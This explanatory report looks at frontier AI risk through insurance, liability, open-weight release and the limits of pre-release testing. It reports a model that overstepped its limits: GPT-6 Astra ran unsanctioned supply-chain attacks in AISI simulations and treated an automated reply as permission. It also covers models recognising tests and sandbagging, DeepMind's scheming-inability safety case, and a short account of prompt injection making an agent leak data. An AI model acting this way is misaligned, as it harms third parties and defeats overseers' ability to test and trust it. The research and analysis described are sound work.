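An insurance policy's conditions can matter more than its coverage limits. Bloomberg Law found that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a customer could lose cover by switching to a new version. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model if read strictly.

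Underwriters need some evidence that an applicant is careful. The OECD essay suggests they look at how well a company follows established guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They could also ask for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC links its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents.

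An underwriter couldn't use any of these to judge how dangerous a frontier model is. Following NIST's framework or obtaining an ISO certificate would mainly show that a developer had sensible procedures, not that its model would refuse to help make a pathogen. AIUC-1 addresses the technology more directly, but an audit of one company's agent can't establish what the underlying model could do when others use it.

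A business's choice of frontier model can indirectly affect the price of its insurance. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that Testudo, a specialist backed by the Lloyd's of London market, sets its quotes partly by which company supplies the underlying model. If several insurers charged more for one developer's models, that developer would lose customers and have a reason to improve. But the prices would mostly reflect the claims that businesses make, such as those over false answers or leaked data. A model that led to few such claims could still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

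### Which AI risks insurers accept

The most systematic survey of the market is *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). It compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairs. Three people independently coded each pair as expressly covered, excluded, unclear or without a public position. They relied on public material, which AI models helped to find.

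Insurers had taken a visible position on only 461 of the pairs. Of these, 243 were express cover, 127 were unclear and 91 were exclusions. The figure for express cover is probably too high, because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in marketing, whatever the terms of the contract. Leung and colleagues call that figure an upper bound.

They then sorted the threats into four tiers:

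| Tier | Examples | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expressly insured | False answers, copyright infringement, biased decisions | Several products offer cover, and most accidents are independent |
| 2. Unclear | Staff using unapproved AI tools, attackers running up a company's AI bill | Older policies may or may not pay |
| 3. Actively excluded | AI-generated designs and specifications in architects' and engineers' policies | Some insurers refuse the risk, though others may accept it |
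| 4. Outside conventional insurance | Agents that are insecure by design, deliberate lies about a company's AI, failure of a widely shared model | Ordinary private insurance doesn't fit |

The fourth tier combines three different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages out. This design is insecure because an attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send them the data. The sensible response is to remove one of those abilities before buying insurance. The second problem is deliberate lies, which insurers have always refused to cover. The third, the failure of a shared model, is the only one that is new for insurance, and the study found no public product that covers the combined losses.

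The threat list concentrates on businesses that use AI, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone would insure a frontier developer against causing an epidemic.

### Who pays now

July's attack on Hugging Face shows how the victim's insurer may end up paying. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or software, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts. But the professional errors cover held by the company operating the AI agent generally requires an alleged wrongful act, so the claimant has to identify something the company did or failed to do.

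Negligence law similarly requires victims to prove that the developer was careless, and those who can't see its records may be unable to. Strict liability would remove this obstacle by making the developer pay even without that proof.

Contracts can also leave losses with deployers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to cover some legal claims against their customers, but Leung and colleagues note that these promises are narrow because providers won't accept open-ended liability for what every customer does. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a flaw in the model costs the hospital $5 million, the hospital can recover only 4% of that from the developer. The cap wouldn't bind patients, who never signed the contract, but they might have to prove fault if they sued the developer.

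A cap is partly justified because the hospital decides how its staff use the model and may be best placed to catch a mistake. But the hospital must rely on the developer to repair the model, and the developer has only $200,000 at stake with this customer.

Developers have little insurance for their size. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of five times that amount and paid part of it from its own resources. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* reported that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside for a year of heavy losses, but it doesn't provide an outsider's judgement of the risk.

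### Losses beyond any company's means

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus warns that no single insurer may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry may not either, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported. (AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits when companies take such figures seriously.)

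Anthropic could in theory pay that much. It has $131 billion on hand, but also about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the losses were $1 trillion, victims would recover only about 13% even if all of Anthropic's cash went to them. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent the other 87%. An insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million has even less at stake.

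Underwriters also lack a claims history. Leung and colleagues found no AI insurer that had published detailed loss data, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found that how often a threat occurred had little to do with how widely it was covered. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

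Insurers are getting more information from lawsuits. US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But most AI litigation so far is about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Better reporting of incidents after release would help insurers price these ordinary harms, though it would help much less in pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

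Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers mispriced guarantees on complicated mortgage products that they didn't understand, and those guarantees made the products more attractive to investors. The OECD essay uses this history to argue that insurers should demand more information from AI companies. It also suggests a danger in letting insurance set the price of release, because a cheap policy on a dangerous model might reassure customers who ought to be worried.

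An insurer that recognises a danger can exclude it from coverage. The developer may then release the model without insurance against that danger, and would get no premium discount for reducing it.

### Compulsory cover and public money

A law could prevent that by making insurance a condition of release, as most US states require drivers to be insured. If insurers excluded a model's risks, the developer could not release it until an insurer agreed to cover them. But the law would have to set a minimum level of cover. Testudo's chief executive said developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times. A $100 billion minimum would amount to a ban on frontier models, while $50 million would leave nearly all of a catastrophic loss uninsured.

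Developers could pool some of the risk. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any operator's plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar fund would give each frontier developer a reason to object to a rival's reckless release.

Some people in the insurance industry want the US government to cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism. Leung and colleagues expect such a backstop to come last, after measures such as spreading work across several models, mutual insurance pools and bonds that pass catastrophic losses to investors. Companies might take less care if taxpayers would pay for the largest losses. The government could charge developers for the protection and vary the price with their safeguards, but officials would then have to decide what each safeguard was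 worth, which insurance was meant to make unnecessary.

The more modest version of this view uses liability alongside regulation. Insurers could price the frequent, limited harms they understand, and a regulator could deal with the rare ones that would bankrupt a developer. The OECD essay similarly presents insurance requirements as a complement to regulation. Liability also depends on insurance, since a victim gains little from a right to sue a company that can neither buy cover nor pay. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* summarises a May 2026 law journal article which argues that expanding liability without considering insurance raises costs and can hurt the people it was meant to protect.

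Insurance might also strengthen voluntary promises. David Sacks, now on a White House AI task force, suggested that if staff report a safety problem internally under the White House Accord, an insurer could in some cases use the report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers. That would give executives a personal reason to act on such a warning, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting it in writing.

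## The view that release should be wide and those who use a model should judge it

Some people want developers to release models widely and let the organisations that use them judge whether each use is safe. Many of them also want developers to publish the weights. They think safety decisions should depend on the use, because the same model can be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. For the same reason, an insurer quoting for an AI agent asks what the customer will use it for.

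Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI Snake Oil. A request for an email telling staff to reset their passwords could come from the IT department or from a thief. The model can't distinguish the two, so it risks either obstructing honest work or helping a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted their comparison of trying to make a model safe with trying to build a computer that nobody could misuse.

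Some knowledge is dangerous in almost any setting. DNA suppliers can screen orders, but once a pathogen is spreading, no filter can block it the way a scanner blocks a harmful email. *AI safety is not a model property* allows a few exceptions to the claim in its title. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

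### How a bank decides

Suppose a bank in the European Union wants a frontier model to help its staff decide on consumer loans. A careful bank would take six steps:

1. **Define the task.** The model will read each application and draft a recommendation, and a loan officer will decide. The bank also lists possible abuses, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the model in a payslip. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list misuse systematically.
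2. **Test on its own data.** The bank runs the model on 2,000 past applications and checks the results for different groups of applicants. It knows whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have.
3. **Run the model beside existing practice.** For three months, the model drafts recommendations that officers don't see, and the bank studies the disagreements. If officers saw the drafts, some would simply follow them.
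4. **Limit permissions.** The model can read the application but can't approve a loan, move money or open other customers' accounts.
5. **Set conditions for stopping.** The bank might suspend the model if more than 1 in 100 recommendations relies on an invented fact. It names a manager who can switch the model off without asking the sales department.
6. **Review when the model changes.** A new version goes through the second and third steps again before it replaces the old one.

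The EU's AI Act will make parts of this compulsory, because it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

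| Duty under the AI Act | Which deployers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as inferring employees' emotions in most circumstances | All | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Those that publish deepfakes, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026 |
| Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs and tell the people affected | Users of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as lending and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
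| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers, among others | 2 December 2027 |
| Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | Users of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a bank uses a general-purpose system for credit decisions and nobody offered the system for that purpose, the Act treats the bank as the system's provider, with heavier duties than a deployer. The bank must then manage the system's risks and write its technical documentation. This fits the case for judging uses, since the law puts the responsibility on whoever chose the risky use.

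Older rules already restrict how banks can use a model. EU data protection law limits important decisions that software makes alone. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so having an officer approve every draft unread may not protect the bank. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks to have an exit plan for outside technology services that support critical functions, and a bank that depended on Fable or Mythos would have needed that plan in June.

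### What the bank can't see

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the bank can't inspect its weights or training. The developer might also adjust a filter or the model's hidden instructions without changing the version name. The bank can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and the resilience rules require audit rights for critical services. An audit would probably cover security and reliability more than the model's inner workings.

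The bank could rerun 500 fixed test cases every week. If the error rate rose from 2% to 6%, errors would rise from about 10 to about 30, and the bank would notice. But a new fault that affected one application in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing in any of the 500 cases.

Open weights solve this problem. They give users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The bank could also keep its customers' data on its own machines and might save money. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reported that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. But a bank that runs its own copy has to secure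 it, and the developer can't remotely fix flaws discovered later.

### Learning through gradual release

Wide use can also reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A developer that runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, whereas customers who hold 10 million conversations a day will run into it about ten times daily.

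OpenAI adopted gradual release early. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor, private and let customers use the model through its servers, where it could watch for misuse and close accounts. In 2022 the company reported that it had worried about political disinformation, but that the misuse it found included spam promoting dubious medical products.

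By March 2025, OpenAI had made this a general principle. It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with people able to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It added that it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only things the model had helped to create. In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that add checks before a model's public release.

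Releasing a model widely and letting its users judge it works best when faults are common enough for people to notice and mild enough to recover from. Medical spam met both conditions, and OpenAI could close the spammers' accounts. If a model could help start an epidemic, people might not see the fault clearly until an epidemic had begun.

### Who wants open weights in 2026

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on X an open letter signed by 25 companies, Fortune (2026) reported. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

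The signatories argue that open weights lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also think safety improves when many researchers can examine a model, since a closed one can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They want policymakers to respond to demonstrated harms instead of assuming that closed models are safer. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than the models.

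Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies can charge for hosting them. Amazon, which signed the letter, unveiled its first open-weight model around the start of December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. OpenAI and Google still keep their strongest models closed.

The political argument for wide release doesn't depend on anyone's profits. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Holding back the best models would leave them with a few companies and governments. Hugging Face's experience in July gives this worry some support. According to a technology executive quoted by Cybernews, Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's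 agents with an open model because it couldn't access a sufficiently capable closed one.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He expects wide access to improve cybersecurity too, because defenders everywhere could use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses.

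But his plan for controlling criminals relies on an unequal distribution of power. He expects the police and military to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. Those models would have to be withheld from the public, at least for a time. He is also less confident about biology, where he says there are few precedents to show how large the risk is.

Meta doesn't leave the whole decision to users either. Earlier in 2026 it declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model over safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In August it published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them.

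### When the user is the danger

The bank has good reasons to judge its loan model carefully, since bad loans cost it money and regulators can fine it. But a ransomware gang is also a user, and it will judge a model by how well it breaks into hospital networks. The gang knows how it will use the model, but that knowledge doesn't make anyone safer. A hospital that has never dealt with the gang or the developer has no say in the decision.

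A developer that hosts its model can close a gang's account, but nobody can cut off a gang that has downloaded the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

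The next version, GLM-5.3, was more worrying. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, records that it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public because Firefox is open-source, which normally helps defenders.

Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on how fast each side can act. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told The Next Web that this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Hugging Face had the skills to run and adapt an open model during an attack,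 but few hospitals could do so.

### How much time does holding back buy?

Supporters of wide release say that withholding a model achieves little because a comparable open-weight model soon follows. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

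AISI tested only the models' hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on one network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

Other tests produce different estimates. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, about eight months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocate's report, used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

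| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability and 4 in hacking |
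| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. A large advance at the frontier can also widen the gap for a while. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Even so, British and American testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

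A head start of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can break into a large number of computer systems, and each month their owners fix 15% of those still vulnerable. Then 52% would still be vulnerable after four months and 32% after seven. A developer could therefore do a lot of good by giving defenders the model first, though a delay of several years would add little once open models had caught up.

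The same delay would achieve less against a biological threat if vaccines or better ventilation took years to prepare, because it would postpone the danger without much reducing it. AISI also warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so the four-to-seven-month lag it found for open models may not hold in biology.

Holding a model back may also lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which the signatories of the July letter defend as a normal way to improve models. Rivals can't easily do this with a model they can't use. The measured lags mostly come from a period when companies released their best models quickly, and open models might take longer to catch up if companies stopped.

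Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that test, a developer has a good case for releasing a hosted model that is no more dangerous than the open ones already available. A company that publishes the most capable open model yet has a weaker case, because nobody could previously download anything as dangerous.

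## Do tests before release predict what happens after it?

Developers, evaluators and regulators all rely on tests run before a model's release. If those tests reliably predict what will happen afterwards, there is a strong case for testing the model thoroughly and then deciding once whether to release it. If they predict poorly, more depends on limiting who can use the model and monitoring what they do with it.

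The invented example of an extra round of tests assumed a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw in time, which made the tests worth $100 million to society, twice their $50 million cost. If the chance were 10%, they would be worth $20 million, and society would do better to spend the $50 million on stronger safeguards or a slower rollout.

### From a test score to a claim about harm

A test produces a score on a task, but a decision-maker wants to know whether people will come to harm. Getting from the score to an answer takes four assumptions, and any of them can be wrong:

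1. The score reflects the model's full ability, and better tools or prompts would not reveal more.
2. The task resembles the real act. Someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail at the bench.
3. The model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that detects a test might deliberately fail a task that would reveal a dangerous ability.
4. People will use the same system that the testers examined. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's abilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and the software around it, and customers may change all of these.

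A little arithmetic shows how much the third assumption matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Its test catches that ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose a dangerous model would hide its ability in half of the cases that the test would otherwise catch. The test then catches only 40% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 6%. An alarm would still be equally strong evidence of danger, because a harmless model never sets it off. Tests like this one therefore give better grounds for withholding a model than for releasing it.

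### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on the second assumption comes from biology. Frontier models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge, so many people worry that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models' knowledge helps novices with physical laboratory work.

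Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, with 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

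Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

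The models were less useful than their benchmark scores suggested, partly because novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

However, the trial can't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but far fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. The researchers later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

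The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the eight weeks were over, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

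A developer couldn't realistically run a trial like this before every release, because it would often have a newer model by the time the results arrived. Occasional trials would still be valuable for checking cheaper tests. If models that scored high on a written test repeatedly provided little practical help in trials, decision-makers could give high scores on that test less weight.

### When a model may recognise the test

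Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested increased during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that misbehaves less in tests after more training may therefore have become safer or better at recognising tests.

The release of GPT-6 Astra a year later shows that two tests of the same model's behaviour can give very different results. OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI also reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

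AISI, the UK's testing institute, got a much less reassuring result when it asked the models to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether they attacked systems outside the exercise's scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AI models simulated the entire environment, so nothing real was at risk, and that AISI turned off the filters designed to block such attacks. Astra carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

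Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model could improve on average while getting worse in one unusual situation. Most everyday coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI designed its scenarios around a kind of misconduct that had already occurred in real incidents. A company that wants help with routine programming might reasonably rely more on OpenAI's simulation, but one that plans to use Astra for security testing should give more weight to AISI's scenarios.

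AISI thinks the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could have biased the rate in either direction, since a model that suspects a test might behave well, or might attack because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI also acknowledges that test awareness limits what its results can show. Neither organisation's percentage forecasts how often Astra would misbehave with real customers.

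AISI tested Astra before its release but published these findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling the model out. The public had an earlier warning in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, which has a section on AISI's evaluation. Socket notes that the card described the simulated attacks, while the launch announcement left them out. A customer who read only the announcement would have got a much more favourable impression.

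AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests, but said detecting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an open technical problem. Even a model that passed every test based on past incidents could fail in a new way after release.

### A test that measured less than the model could do

In the biology trial, experts expected AI to help novices much more than it did. AISI, by contrast, underestimated AI's hacking ability. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

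Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI published the results on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve a model's performance. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no security team to respond, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The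 result is therefore a floor for the models' ability, but not for the harm criminals could cause with the public versions.

An earlier result might not have changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since August. A rule that applies stronger safeguards when tests are inconclusive depends less on measuring the ability exactly and more on whether the safeguards work, which also needs testing.

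### How Google DeepMind built a safety case

Because no single test can settle whether a model is safe, a developer may combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model was unable to scheme, is one of the clearest public examples. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lays out its structure, which has four parts:

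1. **Claim:** The model could not cause severe harm in a particular deployment, even if its aims conflicted with those of its developer.
2. **Argument:** To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have at least a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind therefore had to show only that Gemini lacked one of these abilities.
3. **Evidence:** Gemini performed poorly on tasks designed to test them. To justify the need for stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.
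4. **Doubts:** DeepMind listed ways the argument might fail. A model might act too quickly for people to oversee, for example, or the tasks might differ too much from real sabotage. It still expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months.

The argument is valid, because a model that lacks either of two abilities required for severe harm can't cause that harm. But both premises have to be true. If a reader is 90% confident that harm requires both abilities and 90% confident that Gemini lacks one of them, and the two judgements are independent, there is only an 81% chance that both premises hold. That leaves a 19% chance that the safety case provides no protection. The chance of disaster is lower, because the model would also have to be misaligned and act on it.

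### What the reviewers found

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually clear about its reasoning, but found serious gaps in every part.

DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. It also hadn't specified whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on services that billions of people use.

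The reviewers also doubted that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to two software failures that required no concealment. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

These examples are weaker than they appear because both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model that deliberately deceives people. Knight's loss was also less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. But the examples do show that DeepMind worded its main claim too broadly, since it covered severe harm of any kind. A stronger objection is that the model's surroundings could provide what it lacks. For instance, an employee might give it documents about the company's security, so it wouldn't have to work out its situation for itself.

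The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the memory, tools and other software it might have in practice. DeepMind also hadn't proved that Gemini wasn't deliberately underperforming, though probably no developer could today. And it hadn't estimated how likely the doubts it listed were, or explained why it accepted them.

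The reviewers may have judged the case too harshly, because they couldn't tell whether it had informed Gemini's release. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was only a research exercise, it didn't need to meet the standard for a release decision.

The review took three months, and DeepMind expected the case to remain valid for four. A developer that waited for such a review before releasing a model would have only about a month before it needed a new case. Reviewers with better access might work faster, since this team had limited contact with DeepMind and spent time reconstructing information the company could have supplied. OpenAI's plan to require safety cases before continuing major training runs would leave even less time for outside review.

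### Whether the decision-maker understands the evidence

A good safety case won't help much if the person deciding doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026 by a team that includes two of the reviewers, warns that this lack of understanding is becoming more likely. Companies decide under time pressure, and AI can now write documents that seem coherent even if nobody at the company fully understands them.

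The paper proposes that decision-makers show in writing that they understand enough to decide. They would have to explain the case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it when the facts change. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. A chief executive might, for example, have to predict which parts of the case would fail if the monitoring system went down for a day.

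The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team designed tests for the company's decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions. The exercise also showed that a deployer like this one would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers don't currently provide.

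AI models may increasingly help with deployment decisions, and they don't always look at the available evidence. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models 900 scenarios, in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity, where they could examine safety evidence before deploying a system or deploy it immediately. When the scenario offered a named safety report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 examined it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3, an older OpenAI model, 48%.

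The models checked for problems more often when a problem would be severe, but responded much less to how likely it was. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. If an undetected problem always caused a failure, checking would save 150 points whenever there was a problem, which averages 15 points per check if the chance of a problem was 10% and 105 points if it was 70%. When checking deducted 60 points, a model that weighed the odds correctly would skip the check at 10% and run it at 70%. Yet across the scenarios, raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the rate of checking by at most 21 percentage points, even though the models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value.

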